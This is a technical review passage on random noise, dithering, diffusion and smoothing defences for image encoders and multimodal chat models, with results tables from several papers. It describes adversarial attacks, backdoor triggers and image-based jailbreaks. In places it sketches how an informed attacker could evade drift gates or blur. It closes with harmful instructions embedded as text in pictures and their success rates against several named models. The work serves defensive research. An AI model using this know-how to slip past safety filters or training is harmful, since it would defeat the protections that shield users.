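If the noise is fixed, an attacker who knows the patterns can tailor the change to them, and the usual certificate no longer holds. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) offers a partial replacement by showing that a vote over noise drawn once in advance is, with high probability, nearly as robust as a classifier that draws fresh noise each time, provided the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can choose from. For a 224 × 224 photograph whose pixel values can each change by whole steps up to 4/255, that logarithm is about 330,000. Five copies were enough against Lucas and colleagues'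 attack, but this guarantee would take far more.

Däubener and Fischer argue in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* that fresh noise helps protect a model. The attacker computes a direction from one set of draws, but the model labels the image using another set, for which the best direction is slightly different. Using more draws during the attack reduces this mismatch but can't remove it, because the attacker still doesn't know the noise at prediction time. Adding noise to the input of a linear model produces no such mismatch, since the gradient is the same for every draw, so any benefit again depends on the network's non-linearity.

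Their calculation also implies that the benefit is limited. To a first approximation, the average damage an attack does depends only on the mean gradient over the noise, and an attacker who samples the noise enough times can follow that mean. The noise still helps if gradients from different samples partly cancel, because the mean gradient is then shorter and each step of the attack is less effective. A fixed classifier that averages its scores over the same noise has the same short gradient.

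## Tests on image encoders against attackers unaware of the noise

Any recovery from added noise must come from the network's non-linearity, and only experiments can show how large it is. Most recent experiments use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Many systems reuse an image encoder like CLIP's unchanged, so one attack can work against all of them. In *Break the Visual Perception*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) built attacks with access to only the image encoder. The attacked images misled several chat models that use the same encoder, even when the user's question changed.

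In nearly all the tests below, the attacker is unaware of the defence and builds the attack against the bare encoder.

### Strong noise in front of CLIP

The clearest result comes from *Beyond False Stability*, in which Malik and colleagues used a large CLIP encoder trained on DataComp-1B, a public dataset. Their eight test datasets cover everyday objects, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite pictures and human actions. The attack was PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 4/255.

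Without a defence, the encoder labelled 76.1% of clean images and 0.01% of attacked images correctly. Adding uniform noise between −48/255 and 48/255 to each pixel value raised accuracy on attacked images (robust accuracy) to 60.5%, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 raised it to 60.4%. The paper reports an average of clean and robust accuracy of 63.0% under the uniform noise, which implies a clean accuracy of about 65.5%, 10.6 percentage points lower than without the defence.

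With the noise in place, the attack therefore lowers accuracy by only about five points. The noise alone causes nearly all the remaining errors. The recovery can't be due to chance, because seven of the eight datasets have between 37 and 196 classes.

The noise reduces the number of correct answers by about 106 per 1,000 clean images and increases it by about 605 per 1,000 attacked images. Adding noise to every image therefore raises overall accuracy only if attackers send more than about 15% of the images. Below that share, a defender might still accept the loss in overall accuracy if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

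The two noises have almost the same strength. Uniform noise between −a and a has a standard deviation of a/√3, which is 0.109 for a = 48/255, against 0.12 for the Gaussian noise. Their nearly identical results fit Malik and colleagues' view that strength matters more than type. But stronger Gaussian noise helped only up to a moderate level. Beyond that, clean and robust accuracy both fell, because the noise destroyed the picture as well as the attack.

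In earlier tests, weaker noise gave much less protection. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added uniform noise of up to 4/255 to attacked images from 16 datasets. When the attack was also limited to 4/255, robust accuracy was 0.06% with the noise and 0.09% without it. Even when the noise was four times as large as the attack, it raised robust accuracy only from 2.7% to 3.9%. Malik and colleagues used noise twelve times as large as the attack. They also found that noise of about the attack's size gave no useful protection.

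Averaging the embeddings of ten copies with the same uniform noise didn't help in the paper's tests. It gave 63.0% clean and 58.9% robust accuracy, both slightly below the results for a single noisy copy. The paper doesn't explain why. Averaging reduces the randomness of a single draw, but it can't restore detail that the noise hides in every copy.

### How noise moves the embedding

Latent drift measures how far an encoder's embedding of an image moves when noise is added to it. Xing and colleagues divide this distance by the length of the original embedding, so that the result doesn't depend on the embedding's scale.

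Under weak noise, attacked images drift less than clean ones. Xing and colleagues called this "false stability", since an image with the wrong label looks more stable than one with the right label. As the noise grows, this reverses, and attacked images drift much further. Xing and colleagues noticed the reversal in 2025, and Malik and colleagues later measured it for uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and changes to colour and geometry, with attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The reversal also appeared with OpenAI's original large CLIP encoder, and with attacks that targeted the image embedding without using class names.

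Xing and colleagues explain the weak-noise effect with calculus. For small noise n, the embedding moves by approximately J·n, where the matrix J holds the slope of each number in the embedding with respect to each pixel. PGD follows the directions in which these slopes have the most effect, and random noise has only a small component in those directions. But random noise also has only a small component in any particular direction on a clean image, so this doesn't show why the attacked image should drift less. Another possible reason is that PGD climbs until the loss almost stops rising, which tends to leave the image where the slopes are small.

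Malik and colleagues suggest that an attacked image sits in a fragile pocket and that strong noise moves it out. Their best evidence is that, as the noise grows, the embeddings of attacked images become steadily more like those of clean images with the same noise, in both angle and distance. This supports a real recovery better than high drift alone, which could mean that the embedding had moved somewhere equally wrong.

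Added noise didn't meaningfully improve robust accuracy, however, in the two adversarially trained encoders that Malik and colleagues tested. These were FARE, a version of CLIP retrained on attacked ImageNet pictures, and DeltaCLIP, whose large-scale training included attacks. In both, clean and attacked images drifted by similar amounts at every noise strength. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' argument that noise does little for a model that is already insensitive to it. It also fits the pocket explanation, because adversarial training should remove such pockets.

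### Using drift to detect attacks

Xing and colleagues turned false stability into a defence called test-time counterattack. The defender first adds random noise of up to 4/255 and measures the relative drift. If the drift is at least 0.2, the defender treats the image as clean and stops there. Otherwise, the defender runs a few steps of PGD on the image, using the distance from the current embedding as the quantity to increase:

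maximize ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, where F is the encoder and δ changes no pixel value by more than 4/255.

The defender doesn't need the correct label for this. They push the embedding away from where the attacker left it, then combine the changes from all the steps, giving later steps more weight.

Against ten-step PGD at 1/255, two counterattack steps raised average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five steps and reached an average robust accuracy of 20.6%. With five steps, accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. In practice, a defender would have to choose the number of steps without knowing the attacker's budget.

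Malik and colleagues replaced the weak-noise trigger with a strong-noise one, which they call a drift gate. The defender adds uniform noise of up to 24/255, runs the encoder once more, and applies the defence only if the drift exceeds 0.85. If the embeddings have length 1, as they do for classification, a drift of 0.85 means that the embedding has rotated by about 50 degrees. The gate left 90.3% of clean images unchanged, whereas the weak-noise trigger had applied the counterattack to more than a quarter of them.

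The table gives their results in percent on the eight datasets. "Extrapolation" means averaging the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moving the original embedding toward that average by 1.4 times the distance between them.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.01 |
| Uniform noise on every image | about 65.5 | 60.5 |
| Extrapolation on every image | 55.2 | 73.9 |
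| Extrapolation with the drift gate | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3 | 70.9 |
| Counterattack with the weak-noise trigger | 61.7 | 69.7 |
| Counterattack with the drift gate | 73.2 | 69.6 |

The gate recovers most of the lost clean accuracy. With the gated counterattack, the accuracy gained on attacked images outweighs the accuracy lost on clean ones once attackers send about 4% of the images, compared with 15% when noise is added to every image. Malik and colleagues chose the noise strengths and the threshold on the same eight datasets, so these figures are probably slightly optimistic. They also report gains on ImageNet and four of its variants, where adding the gate to the counterattack raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 56.1% to 66.2%.

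Three rows have a higher robust accuracy than clean accuracy, which would be impossible against the best attack because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Against the ungated counterattack, an attacker who knew of the defence could get 79% of images mislabelled by submitting ordinary photographs. The robust scores are high because these defences process images as if they had been attacked and try to reverse the attack. PGD pushes the embedding away from the correct label, so moving it back tends to restore that label. On a clean image, the same step moves a correct embedding away from where it should be.

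The gate hides this weakness from an unaware attacker, but an attacker who knew of the weakness might exploit it. The attacker could raise the drift of a nearly clean image until the gate opens, so that the defence itself causes the wrong label.

Malik and colleagues report that under an attack called EOT-PGD, the gated counterattack's average of clean and robust accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 70.4%. This doesn't show that the gate withstands an attacker who plans for it. EOT is normally a technique for adaptive attackers, but the paper describes its attacks as built against CLIP without any defence, and a bare encoder has no randomness for EOT to average over.

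The drift gate can't help FARE or DeltaCLIP because clean and attacked images drift similarly in both. Xing and colleagues had the same problem with other adversarially trained encoders, so they measured drift with the original CLIP encoder instead. Their counterattack then raised FARE's robust accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9%, but added only two to three points for two other adversarially trained encoders.

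The 60.5% that noise gives an ordinary encoder is not directly comparable with the 49.9% that Malik and colleagues report for DeltaCLIP, because the noise defence had the advantage of being hidden from the attacker. DeltaCLIP's protection is in its weights, where PGD can act on it directly.

### Later detectors and corrections

Several later defences use more than one noise level. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the drift under noise of up to 4/255 from the drift under noise of up to 32/255. If the difference is large, it treats the image as attacked and applies a counterattack. It then averages predictions over simple transformations of the image. Its reported robust accuracy across 16 datasets is 56.9% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but with an attack budget of only 1/255.

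Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, counterattack both the original image and a slightly altered copy. The strength of each counterattack depends on how far the embedding moves under small rotations, blur, noise and colour changes, rather than on a yes-or-no trigger. On ten datasets, with 100-step PGD at 4/255, their method reached 45.2% robust accuracy, compared with 6.8% for Xing and colleagues' counterattack. Clean accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 58.9% without a defence. The method took 0.14 seconds per image instead of 0.06, and an attacker who planned for it reduced its robust accuracy to 17.5%.

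*ReACT-CLIP* adjusts the strength of the noise itself. Malik and colleagues measure drift under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 and σ = 0.05, then compute the relative increase:

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.

They average the embeddings of ten copies with noise of strength σ = 0.03 + 0.042r, then move the original embedding twice the distance to that average. If the embedding drifts by 0.2 under the weak noise and 0.5 under the stronger noise, then r = 1.5 and σ = 0.093. They found the best noise level by trial for attacks of four sizes on one dataset, and based the rule on those results. Larger attacks needed stronger noise, so no single level worked well for all of them.

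A second measurement helps to decide whether to intervene. It compares the class probabilities before and after a mild change to the image, because these tend to stay the same for clean images. With r alone, the defence correctly left 74.2% of clean images unchanged. Adding the second measurement raised this to 95.4%, counting only images that the undefended encoder had labelled correctly.

The results are averages over 12 datasets. Clean accuracy was 65.4%, against 66.5% without a defence. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD varied little with the attack budget, at 58.5% for 1/255, 61.0% for 4/255 and 59.8% for 16/255. The best competing method fell from 55.9% to 13.3% over the same range. Adapting the noise level accounts for most of the difference. With a fixed level and the same drift measurement as the trigger, robust accuracy at 16/255 was only 10.6%.

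The flat accuracy curve also suggests that the larger attacks were weaker than they could have been. An attacker allowed to change pixels by 16/255 can use any change that fits within 1/255, so accuracy against the best attack can't rise as the budget grows. Here, though, attacks at 1/255 did slightly more damage than attacks at 16/255. PGD probably used the extra budget to push the embedding further from the correct label, which made the attack easier to detect. The detector caught 93.2% of attacks at 1/255 and all of them at 16/255. An attacker who knew about the detector would have no reason to push the embedding so far.

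Robust accuracy for the same defence also varies widely between papers. At an attack budget of 4/255, Xing and colleagues report 20.6% for their counterattack, while *ReACT-CLIP* reports 23.3%, Kim and Um 6.8%, and *Beyond False Stability* 69.7%. The 69.7% result came from a larger encoder with different training data, and the papers also differ in their datasets and numbers of PGD steps. Kim and Um used the published code's default settings, which may mean two counterattack steps instead of five. A robust accuracy from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how the defence would perform on another system.

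### Dithering, with and without blur

Belousov and colleagues tested quantization noise in detail. They applied Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, to images before giving them to DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. Some versions of the defence then blur the dithered picture by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the 9 × 9 square around it.

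The attacks had a budget of 3/255 and ran for 50 steps. Apart from PGD, the most informative was the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA). At each step, SIA makes several copies of the image, applies random changes such as resizing, rotation and noise to separate blocks, and averages the gradients. This makes the attack more likely to still work after the defender alters the image, and the attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in place.

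The table gives classification accuracy in percent on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The second column gives an estimate of how far dithering typically moves a pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. The estimate assumes that rounding errors are evenly spread, which makes the typical change about a third of the gap between levels.

| Levels per colour | Typical change | Clean | PGD | SIA | Clean, with blur | PGD, with blur | SIA, with blur |
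|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dithering | 0 | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| 2 | 85 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 27.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 80.2 |
| 3 | 42 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 28 | 93.3 | 84.8 | 55.4 | 90.8 | 89.5 | 77.7 |
| 5 | 21 | 94.2 | 78.4 | 33.3 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 75.5 |
| 6 | 17 | 93.8 | 71.3 | 18.4 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 73.4 |
| 8 | 12 | 93.7 | 56.5 | 6.4 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
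| 10 | 9 | 94.8 | 41.7 | 2.1 | 90.8 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| 15 | 6 | 94.8 | 20.5 | 0.8 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 70.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 94.9 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 70.4 |

Without blur, dithering follows the same pattern as random noise on CLIP. With 20 levels, it changes pixels by about as much as the attack does and gives little protection. With four levels, its typical change of 28 steps matches that of Malik and colleagues' strong uniform noise, and robust accuracy under PGD reaches 84.8%. DINOv2 loses only 1.6 points of clean accuracy at this setting. The loss may be this small partly because the encoders and datasets differ, and partly because Floyd–Steinberg dithering preserves the average brightness of each small area and puts most of its error into fine grain.

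The effect of blurring a dithered picture is clearest with two levels per colour channel. Before blurring, the picture contains only fully on and fully off colour values, and DINOv2 classifies 27.5% of clean pictures correctly. Blurring averages the dots into intermediate shades and raises clean accuracy to 89.3%.

Blur also provided most of the protection. Blur alone gave 88.6% accuracy under PGD and 69.7% under SIA. Adding three-level dithering barely changed the PGD result, at 89.0%, but raised the SIA result by about ten points to 79.6%. A diffusion denoiser at its strongest setting scored 79.4% under both attacks, but only 80.6% on clean pictures.

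The defence also worked on other tasks. For outlining objects, measured by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, dithering to three levels with blur scored 72.1% on clean pictures and 64.6% under SIA, compared with 79.3% and 21.3% without a defence. Dithering harmed larger versions of DINOv2 less. In an image retrieval test with the largest version, three levels without blur scored 88.6% on clean pictures and 88.9% under SIA, compared with 88.9% on clean pictures without a defence. Adding blur reduced the score under SIA to 83.2%.

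The retrieval results also show that a defence can easily pass a test against unaware attackers. With the smallest version of DINOv2, PGD reduced the retrieval score from 84.5% to 0.5%, and mirroring the attacked image from left to right raised it back to 82.0%. A mirror flip adds no noise and removes no information, and an attacker who expected it could easily prepare for it. Against SIA, an attack that includes flips among its random changes, the same defence scored 4.0%.

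### Dithering against an informed attacker

Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the defender will round the image. This attacker rounds the image to between 3 and 15 levels, either at every step or half the time, and ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient, as in the simplest form of BPDA. The researchers tried ten combinations and reported the most damaging one.

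With three levels and blur, accuracy under SIA fell from 79.6% to 77.3%. Without blur, it fell from 75.2% to 69.3% with three levels and from 55.4% to 45.9% with four. Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective under adaptive attack and that blur provides additional protection.

The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the attack as described imitates the rounding but not the blur. Blur is a weighted average, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient and treat it as one more layer of the network. Yet the "informed" attack on blur alone left 67.4% of pictures correctly classified, barely less than the 69.7% for the unaware attack. An attacker who included the blur would probably do much better, for example by putting the change into broad patterns that survive blurring.

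The rounding part of the attack also worked badly. When the attacker rounded to three levels at every step, matching the defence exactly, accuracy rose to 89.9%. Belousov and colleagues attribute this to constant rounding constraining the gradients too much. Knowing more about the defence can't weaken the best available attack, because the attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. The result therefore points to a poor attack, and a better one might give a much lower accuracy.

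### Comparing noises at equal strength

The strength of the noise clearly matters more than whether it is uniform or Gaussian, but how the error is arranged across the picture also makes a difference. With three levels, plain rounding typically moves a pixel value by about 37 steps, compared with 42 for Floyd–Steinberg dithering. Plain rounding scored 80.1% under PGD and 65.7% under SIA. Dithering scored about eight points higher under PGD, ten points higher under SIA and six points higher on clean pictures, even though its typical change was slightly larger.

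In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues did not test impulse, shot, speckle, periodic or quantization noise. A fair comparison would first match their strengths. On a mid-grey picture, before clipping, these settings all have the same root-mean-square strength as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12:

| Noise | Matching setting |
|---|---|
| Shot | λ ≈ 35 |
| Speckle | σ = 0.24 |
| Impulse | p ≈ 6% |
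| Periodic | amplitude ≈ 43/255 |
| Plain rounding | 3 to 4 levels |

If only the strength of the noise mattered, each of these noise types would restore about 60% of attacked images on the same eight datasets. Shot and speckle noise would probably do worse on dark pictures, where they are weaker, and the effect of impulse noise would depend on how the encoder responds to specks. Periodic noise might fail to move the embedding out of a small, unstable region, because it changes the image in very few directions.

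### Hidden triggers planted in training

In a backdoor attack on an encoder, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to respond to a chosen pattern, called a trigger, such as a small black-and-white sticker. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer when a picture contains the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

Noise is less promising here, because the trigger needn't be faint or finely fitted to the model. Software can look for a checkerboard of 16 × 16 pixels on a mid-grey background by multiplying each pixel value by the corresponding value of the pattern and adding up the products. The checkerboard produces a total about 115 times the typical total from Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12. For a trigger of only 4/255 spread over the whole picture, the ratio is still about 50.

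Other types of noise do no better. Impulse noise at p = 5% replaces about 13 of the sticker's 256 pixels. Speckle and shot noise leave its black squares unchanged, and plain rounding doesn't change its black or white squares, since black and white are always among the rounding levels.

An encoder detects patterns imperfectly, so noise might still disable a backdoor if the triggers in the training data had no noise. But an attacker who controls some of the training pictures can add noise to the triggers, and the model would learn to recognise them despite it. The drift gate may not help either, because it relies on noise easily changing the encoder's response to attacked images, and training can make the response to a trigger as stable as the response to an ordinary object.

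## Noise in front of multimodal chat models

In a chat model such as LLaVA-1.5, a small network converts the image encoder's output into the same form as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then answers the user's question about the image.

Strong noise helps multimodal chat models much as it helps CLIP alone. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack cut the model's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, from 100.3 to 1.1, and its accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.5% to zero. Gaussian or uniform noise restored both to levels comparable with those of models with adversarially trained encoders, and results on clean pictures changed little. The noise also raised the cosine similarity between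 the visual features of attacked pictures and their clean originals from 0.53 to 0.71. The recovery held against an attack that averaged over the noise, but Malik and colleagues say it does not extend to fully adaptive attackers.

A chat model can also fail by giving an unsafe answer. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can alter a picture so that the model complies anyway. Researchers call this a jailbreak. The picture can be unrelated to the request.

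### Combining answers written in free text

A classifier shown ten noisy copies of a dog photograph can return "dog" every time, while a chat model may write ten different correct sentences. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, point out that treating every possible answer as a separate class makes a vote useless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 pieces.

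Their solution is to have a second language model judge the answers. It can label each one harmful or harmless, or group answers that mean the same thing. The defender then counts these labels or groups as in randomized smoothing. With two classes and a judge that errs at rate ε, the corrected lower bound is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

where q is the lower bound on the share of copies that the judge puts in the majority class. With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944. The correction raises the bound because random mistakes make a large majority look smaller than it is. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q itself is a safe lower bound for any judge that is wrong less than half the time.

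That conclusion holds only if the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose it never mislabels a harmless answer but labels 30% of harmful ones harmless. If 40% of the answers are harmless, the judge will label 58% of all answers harmless. The certificate still guarantees the judge's majority verdict, even though most of the answers are harmful.

Seferis and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. Using 100 copies gave about 60% of the certified radius that 1,000 copies gave, and about half of what 10,000 gave. The formula gives similar ratios when every copy receives the same verdict, with radii of 0.75, 1.23 and 1.60. Attacks that aim for unsafe answers often have a budget of 16/255 or more, which on a 224 × 224 picture is an L2 distance of about 24, far larger than any of these radii. Speed was less of an obstacle, as 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four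 A100 processors and 1,000 took 38.

A safety filter avoids the problem of free text because it outputs a label. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certified LLaVA-Guard, which labels a picture and its accompanying text safe or unsafe. The method adds noise to the picture and randomly replaces word pieces in the text. On 100 examples where only the combination was unsafe, the certificate covered an average picture change of length 3.76 together with one added word piece. The filter flags an input if the estimated share of "unsafe" verdicts exceeds 0.0046%, so one such verdict among 10,000 randomly altered copies is enough. This makes the filter hard to evade, but it may also flag harmless material. Each certificate took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor.

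### SmoothGuard

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, give up the guarantee and use only ten copies. For each question, the defence works as follows:

1. Make nine copies of the picture with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, and keep the original as the tenth.
2. Ask the chat model the same question about each copy.
3. Convert the ten answers to embeddings with RoBERTa, a small language model.
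4. Divide the embeddings into two clusters with the k-means algorithm, which puts each one with the nearer of two centres.
5. Take the larger cluster and return the answer closest to its centre.

Su and colleagues expect the attack to succeed on only a minority of the copies, which would put the resulting answers in the smaller cluster. They also describe a vote based on sentiment analysis, but their formulas use only the clusters.

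The method amplifies whatever the model does most often. If each of nine independent answers has a 30% chance of being unsafe, the majority is unsafe about 10% of the time, and this rises to about 90% if the chance is 70%. These figures assume that the clusters separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The algorithm always makes two clusters, so when all ten answers agree in substance, it splits them by something else, such as wording or length.

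Su and colleagues prepared an adversarial picture for each model in advance and paired it with harmful requests from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark. They used another model, LlamaGuard-7B, to judge the answers. Averaged over seven categories, the attack succeeded on 41.4% of requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B without the defence and 23.5% with it. The defence helped much more with fraud, where the rate fell from 51.3% to 16.9%, than with sexual content, where it fell from 54.1% to 45.9%.

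Qwen2.5-VL-7B resisted the attack much better to begin with, and its average rate fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. Across the 833 requests in the seven categories, the number of unsafe answers fell from 22 to 10. Both models are now old, since LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Qwen3-VL has succeeded Qwen2.5-VL.

In a smaller test with an undefended rate of 58.8%, noise at σ = 0.1 lowered the rate to 30.9% and noise at σ = 0.3 lowered it to about 26%. Stronger noise did not consistently lower it further. Noise at σ = 0.1 reduced usefulness only a little. On POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL improved slightly and LLaVA-1.5 got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy began to decline above σ = 0.3.

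Most of the extra computation comes from making ten model calls per question instead of one, and clustering the answers adds a little more. Su and colleagues did not test ten answers to the same picture without noise, so part of the benefit may come from choosing a typical answer rather than from the noise. They also report no attack that takes the defence into account. Every picture in the safety test carried the attack, so the results don't show how the noise affects the safety of answers about ordinary pictures.

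### Noise as a cause of unsafe answers

Adding noise to ordinary pictures can make a chat model less safe, even with no attacker involved. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) showed models a harmless picture together with 1,200 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They counted an answer as unsafe if an automatic scorer rated any kind of toxicity above 0.5. They repeated the test with Gaussian noise added to the picture.

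The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Clean picture | Noise, σ about 0.1 | Noise, σ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 34.8 | 44.1 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.7 | 60.1 | – |
| InternVL2 8B | 50.5 | 57.2 | – |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 45.4 | 46.4 | 48.5 |
| Ivy-VL 3B | 29.9 | 35.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 46.1 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 43.9 | 51.5 | 54.0 |

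The rate rose for all seven models. Results for MiniGPT-4 on the clean picture varied by about 1.6 points between runs, so the small increases for LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 are weak evidence by themselves, but the increases of seven points or more are stronger evidence. The noise in the middle column is about as strong as the noise that restored CLIP's accuracy in the previous section, so a defender who copied that setting could make a chat model's answers about ordinary pictures less safe. All seven are small open models from 2023 to early 2025, and several have successors. The test measures toxic language, not whether a model gives dangerous instructions.

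*MoHoBench* (2025) provides independent support from another kind of refusal. It tests whether models decline questions that a picture can't answer. In five Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models, Gaussian noise and, to a lesser extent, shot noise generally made refusals rarer. Lower contrast had mixed effects, with some models refusing more often. *MoHoBench* suggests that a noisy picture still shows enough for a model to answer with false confidence, while a very dark one does not.

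Wang and colleagues conjecture instead that noise may move the embedding into regions that safety training didn't cover, because most chat models learn from clean pictures. This is plausible, but the inequality they give in support implies that noise makes harmful text less likely, since it states that noise increases the difference between the model's answer and a harmful target text. The measured increase doesn't depend on that argument, but its cause remains unknown.

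Noise also made the models less useful. On MM-Vet, a test of reading, arithmetic and general knowledge about pictures, InternVL2's score fell from 59.9 to 54.4 and MiniGPT-4's from 26.7 to 24.0.

### Safety training on noisy pictures

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on noisy pictures. Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones to preserve usefulness. In half of the safety examples, the harmful request comes with a random photograph or no picture. This matches jailbreaks that use an unrelated picture. They add Gaussian noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.15 to 70% of the pictures during training. The training adjusts the image encoder through a small set of added weights and, for MiniGPT-4, also adjusts the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. It takes about three hours on one A100 processor.

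After training, MiniGPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of prompts with a clean picture and 16.5% with a noisy one, down from 34.8% and 44.1%. InternVL2's rates fell to 29.9% and 34.5%, so noise still made its answers somewhat less safe. The models lost little usefulness. InternVL2's MM-Vet score on clean pictures fell from 59.9 to 56.2 and LLaVA-1.5's from 33.0 to 30.3, while MiniGPT-4's barely changed.

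Training on VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset, made InternVL2 about as safe on clean pictures but reduced its MM-Vet score to 42.9. When noise was added to the pictures, the VLGuard-trained model gave unsafe answers to 39.9% of prompts. The two training methods differ in both their data and their use of noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much the noise contributed.

Training on noise did not make the models resistant to attack. When Wang and colleagues ran PGD against the retrained models with a budget of 32/255, the unsafe rates rose to between 53.7% and 70.6%. They therefore put a diffusion model in front of the retrained models and called the system DiffPure-VLM.

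### From an attack to something like noise

DiffPure-VLM resizes the image to 256 × 256 pixels and applies DiffPure, the diffusion defence discussed earlier, with 50 to 150 steps. The retrained chat model then answers questions about the result. Wang and colleagues found that these settings leave faint, roughly Gaussian differences from the original image, which the retrained model has learned to tolerate.

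They measured the shape partly by kurtosis, the average of ((X − μ)/σ)⁴ over all pixel differences X, where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and they accepted values up to 6. This is a loose criterion, since even the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, has a kurtosis of 6. Their other measure compares the sorted differences with those expected from a normal distribution. Both measures ignore where in the picture the differences are, so a carefully arranged attack would pass as noise if its values followed a normal distribution.

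The chat models' behaviour is better evidence. Without safety training, MiniGPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2% of prompts under attacks of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. After 50 diffusion steps, the rates fell to 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%, almost the same as the 44.1% for a harmless picture with Gaussian noise, so the diffusion model had removed the attack's extra effect but not the harm done by noise.

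This makes the procedure a poor choice for an untrained model. If it also brings the unsafe rate on ordinary pictures to about 44%, then for MiniGPT-4 it would add about nine points on ordinary pictures and remove about nine on pictures attacked at 16/255. Applying it to every picture would then reduce the overall unsafe rate only if more than half of the pictures were attacked. For attacks at 64/255, the threshold would be about 29%.

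Safety training removes most of this cost. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the retrained models, with attacks at 32/255.

| Retrained model | Clean | Noisy | Attacked | Attacked, then 50 steps | Attacked, then 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 29.9 | 34.5 | 70.6 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 43.6 | 42.3 | 62.5 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 16.0 | 16.5 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 11.9 |

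After diffusion, each model is about as safe as it is with a clean or noisy picture. Stronger attacks take more diffusion steps to counter. At an attack strength of 64/255, 50 steps left MiniGPT-4 at 30.3%, while 100 steps brought it down to 10.6%. Wang and colleagues recommend 100 steps as a compromise between protection and computing time. The attacks targeted the chat model alone, so these results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the diffusion step.

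### Instructions written in the picture

An attacker can also write a harmful instruction in the picture as ordinary, visible text. Web pages and screenshots can carry such text to a model that operates a browser or a computer. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, turned each of 1,000 harmful prompts into a picture of black text on a white background. They asked four models to follow the instructions in the pictures, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers gave harmful help.

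They then altered the pictures in several ways, including adding Gaussian noise of unstated strength. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded. Letters were 20 pixels high except where stated. The unaltered pictures appear twice because the paper reports two results for them.

| Form of the instruction | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
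| Picture, unaltered | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Picture, unaltered, other result | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Picture with Gaussian noise | 5.1 | 16.6 | 74.4 | 41.8 |
| Picture with heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| Picture with 6-pixel letters | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Typed as text, no picture | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

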